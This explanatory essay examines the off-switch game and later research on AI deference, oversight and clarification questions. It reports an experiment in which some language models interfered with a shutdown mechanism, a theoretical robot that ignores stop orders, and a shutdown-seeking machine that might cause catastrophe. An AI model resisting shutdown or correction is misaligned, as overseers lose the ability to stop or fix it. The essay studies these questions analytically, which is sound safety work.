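If people can answer only a limited number of questions, designers have to decide which ones the machine should ask. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) starts with a trained machine whose habits stay fixed and adds a small control layer on top. At each step the machine proposes an action, and the layer either *plays* it (carries it out) or *asks* the human. At the same moment, the human chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*. If the layer asks and she oversees, she can replace the action or shut the machine down. Otherwise the action goes ahead. She can't overrule an action that the layer plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what makes a machine defer voluntarily.

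The layer doesn't have to be unsure what she wants, because the designer sets the rewards that give it reasons to ask. So the problem of a robot that stops deferring once it has learned her preferences doesn't arise in the same form.

The main guarantee is that if the layer gains by playing in a situation where it used to ask, the human doesn't lose by the change. This requires two conditions. The game must be a *Markov potential game*, in which a single quantity Φ, depending on both players' strategies, rises or falls by exactly what either player gains or loses by changing strategy alone. We can then write

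machine's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's strategy

human's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the machine's strategy

Suppose the machine gains 2 by playing instead of asking. The human's strategy hasn't changed, so Φ rises by 2. Her value therefore rises by 2 plus any change in her own term. The other condition, the *ask-burden assumption*, is that her own term does not fall when the machine asks less. If it fell by 3, perhaps because she valued being consulted for its own sake, she would lose 1 overall.

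Designers can meet both conditions by giving the two players the same reward, which makes the guarantee immediate because whatever benefits one benefits the other. Overman and Bayati acknowledge this and present the conditions as specifications for a designer to meet. They also describe a version with different rewards, in which overseeing always means shutting the machine down. Among other things, that version requires the human to value the results of the machine's action at least as much as the machine does. The coffee robot breaks that condition whenever the woman doesn't want coffee, because the errand is then worth 1 to the robot and −10 to her, so the guarantee doesn't cover the case that started the debate.

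Small differences between the human's and the machine's rewards can also lead to large losses. Suppose the two rewards share a part, and each player also has a private part worth at most κ per step. A change that benefits the machine can then reduce the human's total discounted reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor on later rewards. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 4.

The shared reward that Overman and Bayati recommend has a large penalty for any unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. If any pair of strategies avoids every unsafe action, then one such pair uses the least possible oversight, and neither player can reduce it alone without allowing an unsafe action. The designer must list the unsafe actions in each situation, which is easier than writing down everything the human wants. But the theorem treats any action missing from the list as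 safe.

In one test, the researchers put lava on the route a simulated agent had learned to take across a grid. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, so for a single step, asking is worthwhile if the chance of lava is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. The simulated overseer didn't know where the agent was going and picked a random move that avoided the lava. After training, the agent stopped entering the lava, and both players intervened on about 28% of steps, down from about half.

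They also trained two language models, one as the machine and one as the human, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the user hasn't said for how long. On test tasks, the machine asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. This shows that two programs can learn to coordinate, but it is little evidence of how well people would do, because a language model played the human.

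The agent on the grid asks even when it is certain that the next step leads into lava, because asking is the only way the layer can stop the machine underneath. A machine that could choose a safe step for itself would have no reason to accept the penalty for asking. So this kind of deference depends on the layer having so few options, not on uncertainty about what people want.

Both players in the oversight game can see the whole situation. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps the same four moves and the penalty for asking but gives each side private knowledge again. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf at speed, and its sensors show that the bracket will give way, which the operator on the floor can't see. A safe grab is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, and she puts the chance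 of a hazard at 30%. She therefore expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would tell the robot to carry on even if it asked. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and since it can't cancel the grab itself, the grab goes ahead.

If the robot and the operator had agreed that the robot asks only when it has seen a hazard, its question alone would make her stop it. The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to her having these values, and asking gains nothing if she doesn't have them. The agreement is therefore worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average.

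Without an agreement, the operator can still learn from what happens. She will start to oversee once she thinks the chance of a hazard is above about 34%. A grab that goes normally but leaves the shelf unstable is twice as likely with a bad bracket as with a good one, so seeing one would raise her estimate from 30% to 46%. But a hazardous grab ends that mildly only one time in ten. The other nine times, she learns from a dropped item or a toppled stack.

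## Has anyone built an AI that works like the robot in the game?

Researchers have built assistants that work partly like the robot, in that they keep an explicit belief about what a person wants and plan around it. Their experiments did not test whether such an assistant would leave an off switch alone.

The off-switch game assumes three things that an engineer would have to supply. The robot needs a probability for each thing the person might want. It needs a model of how her choices reveal what she wants, which in the game is the policy π. It also has to plan with both, to tell whether acting now is worth more than learning first. In the game, this planning takes a line of algebra, because the goal is a single number and the robot has three moves.

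### A helper in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero*, from a Berkeley group that includes Russell, combines all three in a version of the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that only she can see, while the assistant moves around the same small plot and tries to help. Both players gain a point for each block either of them correctly places or removes, and lose a point for each mistake. The game has more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

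No program could list that many houses and give each a probability. The researchers instead trained a neural network to predict, from everything that has happened so far, how likely each kind of block is at each spot. If the network gives a plank a 0.8 chance of being right, placing one is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. If it gives a 0.4 chance, placing one is worth −0.2, and the assistant does better to wait and watch. The same network predicts the person's next move. For planning, the researchers adapted AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. The assistant searches through sequences of its own moves and the person's likely replies, and scores them using its predictions about the house.

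A standard method that learns by trial and error, without separating prediction from planning, failed at this task. Most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building and doing the work itself. A small change to the shared payoff can therefore bring back the conflict in the coffee story.

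The model of the person also mattered a great deal. The researchers tried eight, two of which assumed that the person chooses moves nearly as well as possible. One of those two was close to the noisily rational human in the off-switch paper, a model that is convenient for proving theorems. Both predicted real players poorly. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%, and the assistants trained with these two models helped least. The best models combined imitation of recorded players with some planning.

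The researchers then used a simulated person to compare their assistant with two others. One imitated human builders, much as a code-completion tool imitates programmers. The other had further training to imitate an expert human helper, which resembles an early stage of chatbot training.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks the simulated person placed or removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 245 |
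| Imitates builders | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitates an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| Trained in the assistance game | 26.0% | 179 |

Sixteen people also played with the assistant. Each built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the expert-imitating assistant, with the assistance-game assistant and with a skilled human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the expert-imitating assistant 1.7, the assistance-game assistant 3.1 and the human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. They particularly liked how it responded to correction. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones.

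That is the part of the experiment closest to the off-switch game, since the assistant treats a person's interference as evidence about her goal. But it can only walk, place a block, break a block or wait. It can't ask a question or stop her from undoing its work, and it has no off switch, so the experiment measured neither deference nor shutdown. The researchers also had the blueprint, so they could compute the true payoff during training. An engineer building a general assistant has no blueprint of what people want, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the robot uncertain about it.

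### Training on human ratings

Companies train most chatbots differently. After a language model learns to predict text, it produces answers, people say which ones they prefer, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes learning from human preferences as a special case of an assistance game, in which the person's actions only give the machine information about the reward. The method does not represent the person as someone who will respond to the answer and whose response the model could plan for.

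*AssistanceZero* adds that raters usually judge one reply at a time, which discourages the model from asking questions or hedging. Suppose a user asks for "last week's report", but there are two, and the model has a 0.6 chance of guessing the right one. If raters give 10 to the right report, 0 to the wrong one and 5 to a question, guessing scores 6 on average and asking scores 5. If they rated the whole conversation and took off 1 for the trouble of answering, asking would score 9, because the user would end up with the right report. Raters can also reward a bad answer that fools them, so the model may learn to look helpful without being helpful.

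A model trained on ratings may still form some internal estimate of what its user wants, but nobody designed that estimate, and no rule ties it to what the model does next. Neth concedes that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximizing expected utility. He assumes such a rule anyway to show that the off-switch theorem has problems even if the assumption holds. For most of the systems people now use, though, this assumption is the most doubtful one.

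Rohin Shah and colleagues argued for the alternative in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They said a machine that first learns a reward from feedback and then pursues it does not choose its actions based on what it could learn from them. An assistant that does both together can ask questions when the answers would matter and put off decisions until it knows more. At the time, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings. The Minecraft assistant was a large step beyond those, and its designers suggested doing the same with language models, using one model to play the user and another to judge whether the conversation achieved the user's goal.

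### Adding the belief to a language model

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a program whose method needs no training. It has a language model write down several guesses about what the user means and rate how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's reply to a question under each guess, estimates how much the reply would improve its next action, and asks only if the improvement is worth the trouble of asking.

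Suppose a user asks for a restaurant table, and the program estimates a 0.7 chance that she wants it tonight and a 0.3 chance that she wants it tomorrow. The right booking is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 1. Booking for tonight is worth 7 on average and asking is worth 9, so the program asks. But if she can correct a wrong booking with a penalty of 2, booking at once is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so the program books. In the experiments, it often acted first when the penalty for corrections was small. On a set of household tasks, it asked about a fifth as many questions as a model specially trained to ask them, and it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for that model.

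This is close to the robot's choice in the off-switch game when asking questions carries a penalty. But REVOIR makes the decision itself after hearing the answer, so it learns in Neth's sense without deferring. A language model also simulated every user. And if none of REVOIR's guesses is right, it has no reason to ask the question that would reveal this. Carey found the same weakness in robots with the wrong model.

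### How often do ordinary models ask?

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when set to reason for longer. These models were worse than REVOIR at judging when a question would help, so the drop may not mean that the extra reasoning had resolved their uncertainty.

Other recent tests suggest that even the strongest models rarely ask users questions. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 44 users, who put 74 web tasks into their own words and often left things out. The nine models being tested could ask up to five questions. On tasks that involved finding information, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 23.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 11.8%, asked in more than 5% of cases. Only 24% of the models' 609 questions concerned something the user had omitted. On average, the models met 69% of the requirements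 with the original instructions and 44% with the users' versions, and making Astra ask a question was not enough to recover the loss.

The same study also includes examples of deference. One simulated user told the model to confirm a fixed price before it sent an offer. The model stopped before sending, and she gave it full marks, but the automatic checker recorded a failure because the offer never went out. Stops that the user had requested account for 11.2% of the cases that lost points. Training a model on that checker's scores would teach it not to stop.

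How often a model asks also depends on the software around it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with information and carry out its commands. The 20,160 runs covered tasks with complete, ambiguous or missing instructions. When information was ambiguous or missing, the models asked in 8.5–10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. Perhaps the harness changed what the models believed or how easy it was to ask. Because the asking rate varied with the harness, it doesn't measure a model's own doubt.

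The agents rarely asked about unclear restrictions. When the instructions omitted a restriction, the agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, and every finished run violated that restriction. It is partly unfair to fault them for this, since nobody had told them about it. But the off-switch robot would do no better if it were sure its plan was good.

Tests of slightly older models found large differences in how often they asked for clarification. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 of 100 sessions with incomplete instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the two that asked did so only about halfway through the work. *LHAW* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked for needless clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. Developers can change this behavior through training.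 An agent described in *CLEAT* (2026) asks for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decides whether to ask 84% of the time.

How often a model asks doesn't by itself show that it weighs whether to ask as the robot in the game does. Overman and Bayati's language models, for example, learned to ask without an explicit belief about anyone's wishes. A better test would keep the wording fixed and vary the model's uncertainty, the stakes and the penalty for asking one at a time, to see whether the rate of asking changes as the formula for Δ predicts.

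### What interference with shutdown can show

In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while a task was unfinished (cited in Davaripour, 2026, *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*). The coffee robot would do the same, but we can't tell from the resemblance why the models did it.

A model may have learned a habit of getting past obstacles because its training rewarded finished tasks. It may have misread its instructions, which told it to finish the work but also to allow something that would prevent it from finishing. Or it may have reasoned as the coffee robot does, the only one of these explanations that would support the coffee argument. Davaripour, who studied a small model's answers to imagined shutdowns, says that a preference for carrying on does not imply a motive.

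Thorstad cautions that the experiment used a single low-stakes task, and that most of the resistance that persisted after clear instructions came from one of the thirteen models. He also reports that researchers at DeepMind removed the behavior in three leading models by telling them more exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that a more capable system was going to replace them, although a machine that valued its own survival should then have resisted more.

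This is fairly good evidence that those models were not coffee robots, since a clearer order would give a coffee robot no reason to comply. But a language model takes much of its goal from its instructions, so the clearer wording may have either corrected a misunderstanding or given the model a different goal. The experiment doesn't show which.

The coffee argument could help here because it predicts that interference should become less common when little of the task remains, when somebody else will finish it, or when interfering would itself harm the result. If the cause is a habit of pushing past obstacles, that habit should also appear with obstacles unrelated to shutdown. If rewording the order changes the behavior while the stakes stay the same, that suggests the wording is the cause.

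A model that always complied would not refute the argument either, since it might have no fixed goal or might not understand how shutdown would affect its task. The cause of interference matters most to whoever has to fix it, because better wording can correct a misunderstanding and changes in training may correct a habit. A model that reasoned like the coffee robot could pass both kinds of test and still interfere later, when it had more to lose by stopping.

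## What does the episode show about turning a thought experiment into a model?

Researchers have learned a good deal about the coffee argument by turning it into a game and changing the rules, though nobody has yet shown that a language model reasons like the coffee robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised the game because people were debating the off switch largely through informal arguments. They proposed giving the robot an exact decision problem and "varying the problem structure and parameters to see how they affect the behaviors". Anyone can use this method on other arguments.

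### From a reason to a number

Only the robot makes choices in the coffee story. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues began by adding a second player and fixing the moves and their order. In the story, the robot may disable the switch as it sees a woman walking towards it, but in the game the robot chooses before she does, and once it has left the decision to her, it can't stop her from switching it off. The game therefore leaves out a robot that tolerates its switch until somebody reaches for it.

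"The Off-Switch Game" then replaced a vague phrase, "a reason to resist", with a quantity, Δ. The robot should bypass the human if Δ is negative and acting looks better than switching off. Two people who agree about the robot's beliefs and the human's habits must now get the same answer, which makes disagreements easier to settle. But Δ doesn't mean quite what the phrase does, because we can have a reason to do something and a stronger reason not to, and Δ gives only the balance. The careless woman's vetoes, for instance, gained 2.7 on bad plans and lost 0.7 on good ones. We would ordinarily say that the robot has a reason to bypass her and a stronger reason not to, but the game records only the difference, a Δ of 2.

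After that they solved the simplest case, a human who never errs, where the proof takes a few lines and works for any belief the robot might have. Finally they changed one assumption at a time, and other researchers have since changed most of the rest:

| Assumption | What the story doesn't tell us | What the game assumes | What happens if we change it | Who showed this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human who never errs | Whether the person at the switch has good judgment | She says yes exactly when U is at least 0 | A robot that is nearly sure of its plan may do better to act without asking | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues |
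| A robot rightly unsure of its goal | Whether the robot's goal could be wrong | Its beliefs about U match the true probabilities | An overconfident robot is hard to correct, and an underconfident one is ineffective | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues |
| A shared payoff | Whether the robot loses anything when people do | Each outcome is worth the same to both players | A robot with a sign error in its reward formula ignores orders to stop | Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* |
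| A fully informed human | Whether she knows what the robot knows | She sees U | The pair sometimes does best if the robot acts without asking | Garber and colleagues |
| Free questions | Whether asking takes time or effort | A plan she approves is worth as much as one carried out unasked | A robot that is sure enough stops asking | Freedman and Gleave, whom Garber and colleagues credit |
| A single round | What happens after the errand | The game ends after one decision | A robot told to stop may stay on to propose another plan | Freedman and Gleave |
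| A robot that maximises expected utility | How the robot weighs risks and responds to news | It picks the move with the highest average payoff | A robot that has to interpret her answer itself may prefer not to hear it | Neth |

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones the result needs, but it can miss what happens when several change together. In the example of the hotel that Alice would probably like, asking her gained her assistant Rob 0.5. If she gives the wrong answer 0.6% of the time, asking still gains about 0.25. If she never errs but a question lowers his payoff by 0.3, asking still gains 0.2. With both changes, asking loses about 0.05, so Rob books without asking. Garber and colleagues, for example, vary what each player knows but keep a rational human, a single round and no penalty for asking, and they leave the combinations to later work.

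### Turning the knobs

Dennett gave similar advice about stories. According to the forum essay *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, he coined the term "intuition pump" in 1980 while criticising the philosopher John Searle's story of a man in a room who doesn't understand Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules. At the time, Dennett treated such stories mainly as a way to persuade people. Later he also valued them as tools for thinking, as long as we "turn all the knobs", changing the details to see whether the story still produces the same intuition. He credited this test to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. If the intuition comes from an oversimplification, we should distrust it.

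The robot has the same reason to disable its off switch whether it is fetching coffee, calculating pi, or bringing insulin to somebody who urgently needs it. But in the insulin case many of us would side with the robot, at least if the person at the switch were a passer-by. So the story prompts two intuitions, that the robot would resist and that its resistance would be alarming, and only the second depends on the errand being trivial.

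The reason someone presses the off switch makes no difference to the robot's calculation either, but it changes whether we think the robot should give way. That suggests the calculation leaves out something we care about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added it by treating the press as evidence about the robot's plan.

A formal model also puts numbers on the factors in a story. From stories alone, we might conclude that a robot should defer to a sensible owner and not to a toddler. In the hotel examples, the answer changes when Alice's error rate reaches about 31% if Rob is quite unsure what she wants, but 1.2% if it is 90% sure. Those figures apply only to the examples, but few people would have guessed from the story that the threshold varies so much.

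Dennett writes in *Intuition Pumps* that all the great and influential philosophy has been "technically full of holes but utterly memorable and vivid". Russell's line about the coffee is also memorable but incomplete, because it omits the premise about what the robot gives up by resisting.

### What the model changed

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has studied what philosophers gain and lose by using formal models. His *Formalization* (2009) describes a formal representation as always "the outcome of a simplification for the sake of clarity". One benefit he lists in *La formalización en la filosofía* (2007), the Spanish translation of a 2000 paper, is that formal work reveals hidden assumptions. His example is that we often talk about what somebody prefers without saying what the alternatives are, but a formal model of preference has to specify them.

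The off-switch game did something similar for the press of the switch. To work out what asking the human is worth, the modeller has to write down π(U), the probability that she allows a plan worth U to her, and so has to decide whether her answer depends on U at all. If it doesn't, the robot learns nothing from her answer and gains nothing by leaving her the switch. The coffee story depends on the assumption that the robot learns nothing about its errand from a press, but a listener can easily miss that assumption.

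Russell had already made the point without the mathematics in his *Scientific American* article. The game added a way to work out how good the human's judgment has to be for the robot to defer to it, given how unsure the robot is.

The game also needs assumptions that the story doesn't. The story doesn't depend on whether asking a question lowers the robot's payoff or whether the woman knows what the robot knows, but the game has to specify both, and either can change the answer. Other assumptions are harder to notice because they treat different things as the same, which Hansson warns that formal models encourage. In the off-switch game, "ask" means both hearing the human's answer and being bound by it. The two have the same payoff in the original game, so the difference doesn't show. Neth separates them by considering answers that mislead the robot and robots that would rather not learn.

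The outcome in which the robot is off also stands for many different situations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assign it 0 "without loss of generality", which is fine as arithmetic. Suppose a car is driving badly, which is worth −5 to its passenger, but stopping in the fast lane would be worth −20. Carrying on is better by 15, so we can set U to 15 and stopping to 0. But to answer correctly, the passenger now has to know what would happen if the car stopped, not just notice that it is driving badly. Garber and colleagues give stopping its own payoff, which can vary with the situation. Nayebi also specifies which states count as shut down, and defines a working switch as one that leads to such a state when the robot waits and the human says no.

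Hansson argues that most of the simplifying happens before any symbols appear. In ordinary English, if you are permitted to enter a building, you are usually also free to stay out. Philosophers use "permitted" in a narrower sense, in which you can be permitted to do something you are obliged to do. Replacing the word with a logical symbol then changes relatively little. The corresponding step in the off-switch game is to let "she switches the robot off" mean that she rejects its plan. People also switch machines off to repair them, to save electricity or because they are going to bed. A reader who skips the algebra and remembers only the verbal summary still relies on the narrower meaning.

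The biggest change was to the question, because Omohundro and Russell were explaining why a machine would resist being switched off, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mainly asked what kind of machine would not. They do prove that a robot certain of its goal has a reason to bypass a human who errs. This result resembles the coffee argument, but the two lead to different conclusions when the human never errs. Suppose the woman's guest turns out to drink tea one time in ten, and she then rightly presses the switch. If the coffee robot gets a payoff of 1 for fetching coffee, it still gains 0.1 on average by disabling the switch. A robot in the game that is certain the coffee is worth 1 to her expects her never to press the switch, so it gains nothing by disabling it. The robot in the game resists because it expects her to be mistaken, while the coffee robot resists because her wishes don't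 affect its payoff. The theorem therefore can't show whether Russell was right about the coffee robot.

The new question was still useful because it lets researchers compare designs. Wängberg and colleagues list four kinds of machine that might accept being switched off or altered: one that is indifferent to it, one that can't learn that it might happen, one that wants it, and one that is unsure of its goal. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) discusses a machine whose main goal would be to get turned off and whose other goal would be some useful task. A machine too weak to shut itself down would do best to get on with the task, and a highly capable one would shut itself down. But Conitzer points out that it might do so by blowing up the world, or might first build other powerful machines to make sure it succeeded. Anyone who gives a machine this goal therefore has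 to worry about instrumental goals again.

### A guarantee or a stand-in?

Neth draws a more general lesson, a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that machines will defer to us. Any such proof needs assumptions about how the machine reasons and what it can find out. If we make strong assumptions, for example that the machine maximises expected utility, is certain to update correctly and has perfect access to our preferences, we can prove interesting guarantees, but many real machines may not meet those assumptions. Weak assumptions cover many more machines but don't let us prove much.

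The less we assume about the human's reliability, the fewer robots the guarantee covers. Suppose each plan is worth either 10 or −10, and the human gives the wrong answer at the same rate for good plans and bad ones. The robot gains by asking only if the probability it gives to a bad plan is between her error rate and 100% minus that rate. If we assume that she never errs, the guarantee covers every robot with any doubt. If we assume only that she errs at most 2% of the time, it covers robots that put the chance of a bad plan between 2% and 98%. If we raise that limit to 20%, the range shrinks to between 20% and 80%. If her answers may be no better than a coin toss, the guarantee covers no robots.

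So the guarantee weakens gradually as the assumption does, and a designer who could measure people's error rates and the robot's uncertainty could still use it. A guarantee also doesn't need all of Neth's strong assumptions. If the switch cuts the power without the robot's cooperation, it doesn't matter whether the robot maximises expected utility or updates correctly. The assumption about the human is the one that changing the hardware can't remove.

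Neth argues that a robot that nearly always defers might not be safe enough, because a single failure could use up a resource we can't replace or cause human extinction. He also sees no good reason to think that failures would be extremely rare, since people often give misleading signals about what they want. There may be assumptions weak enough to cover nearly every plausible machine and strong enough to prove something useful, but he thinks we know too little about future machines to tell.

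Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a different standard in mind when they compared their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two suspects does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. People accept it as a model even though it leaves out details of real cases, such as the suspects' lawyers. The off-switch game is likewise meant to represent more complicated situations, with many people and machines, long interactions, deception and even physical force. They kept the model as simple as they could and expected its main lesson, that machines should be uncertain about the quality of their actions, to hold more widely.

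Hansson's account of counterexamples supports them. A reasonably simple model of a complicated subject always leaves out something relevant, so a critic can always find a case that it gets wrong. If handling the case would make the model much more complicated, he thinks it is appropriate to keep using the model and remember its weaknesses. Similarly, the philosopher Timothy Williamson observes in *Model-Building as a Philosophical Method* (2019) that much scientific progress consists in providing better models, and says that philosophers have used the method successfully too.

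The defence works for the claim that uncertainty can give a machine a reason to defer. That claim has held up in models with fallible humans, with many kinds of belief and with a robot that learns people's tastes from their choices. Neth himself accepts the broad idea that we should teach machines what we want as we go along. But the defence doesn't work for the claim that a particular machine will defer, just as the Prisoner's Dilemma can't guarantee that two particular suspects will betray each other. According to Neth, Russell treats the theorem as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI", and for that purpose each row of the table is a serious objection.

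Some of the later models count as progress in Williamson's sense because they contain the original game. Overman and Bayati recover it from theirs by allowing only one decision and having the human always oversee. We can therefore see which added feature changes the answer, which is much harder with informal objections. But two models with the same moves may still explain the robot's behaviour differently, as when Overman and Bayati's model relies on learned rewards and the original relies on uncertainty.

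Hansson proposes a rough measure of whether a formal treatment is worth having. We sort the questions it raises into three groups: new angles on old questions, new questions that matter even without the formalism, and questions that exist only because of the formalism. We then compare the first two groups with the last. The off-switch game does well on this test. It gave people a better way to discuss whether we could always turn a machine off, and it led Neth to ask how listening to someone differs from deferring to them. Whether to model a fallible human as a noisy chooser or as a rational player who sometimes wants the opposite belongs mostly in the last group. So does the question of what a robot does when two moves are exactly tied.

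### Trying the method on a rented flat

To model the claim that tenants never paint their flats because they don't own them, we ask what each person can do and what number could replace "no reason to paint". The tenant can paint or not, and the landlord can end the lease. Suppose painting costs the tenant 300 dollars and she values a brighter flat at 20 dollars a month. She has a reason to paint if she expects to stay for more than 15 months. An owner who plans to move out after a year would lose 60 dollars by painting, just as a tenant would, unless the paint raised the selling price. So whether painting is worthwhile depends on how long people expect to stay, which the claim doesn't mention. Ownership makes a difference only in that an owner may be able to sell the improvement.

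Whether the tenant should buy the paint also depends on why the lease ends. If the landlord ends it with a probability of 5% each month, whatever the tenant does, she will stay for 20 months on average. The paint is then worth 400 dollars to her, and she should buy it. But if the landlord would see a smarter flat as a chance to find a richer tenant, painting might raise the probability to 8%. She would then stay for 12.5 months on average, the paint would be worth only 250 dollars, and she should not buy it.

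Next, we should list the assumptions we added to make the sums work, and change them one at a time. For instance, we assumed that she never tires of the new colour. If she enjoys it only half as much after the first year, it is worth about 292 dollars even with the landlord who ends leases at random, so she shouldn't paint.

Finally, we should check that we are still answering the original question. We could easily start designing a lease that gets tenants to paint. For example, if the landlord who prefers richer tenants paid 100 dollars towards the paint, the tenant would pay 200 for something worth 250 to her. Knowing how to design such a lease might be more useful, but it wouldn't tell us how many tenants paint under their current leases.
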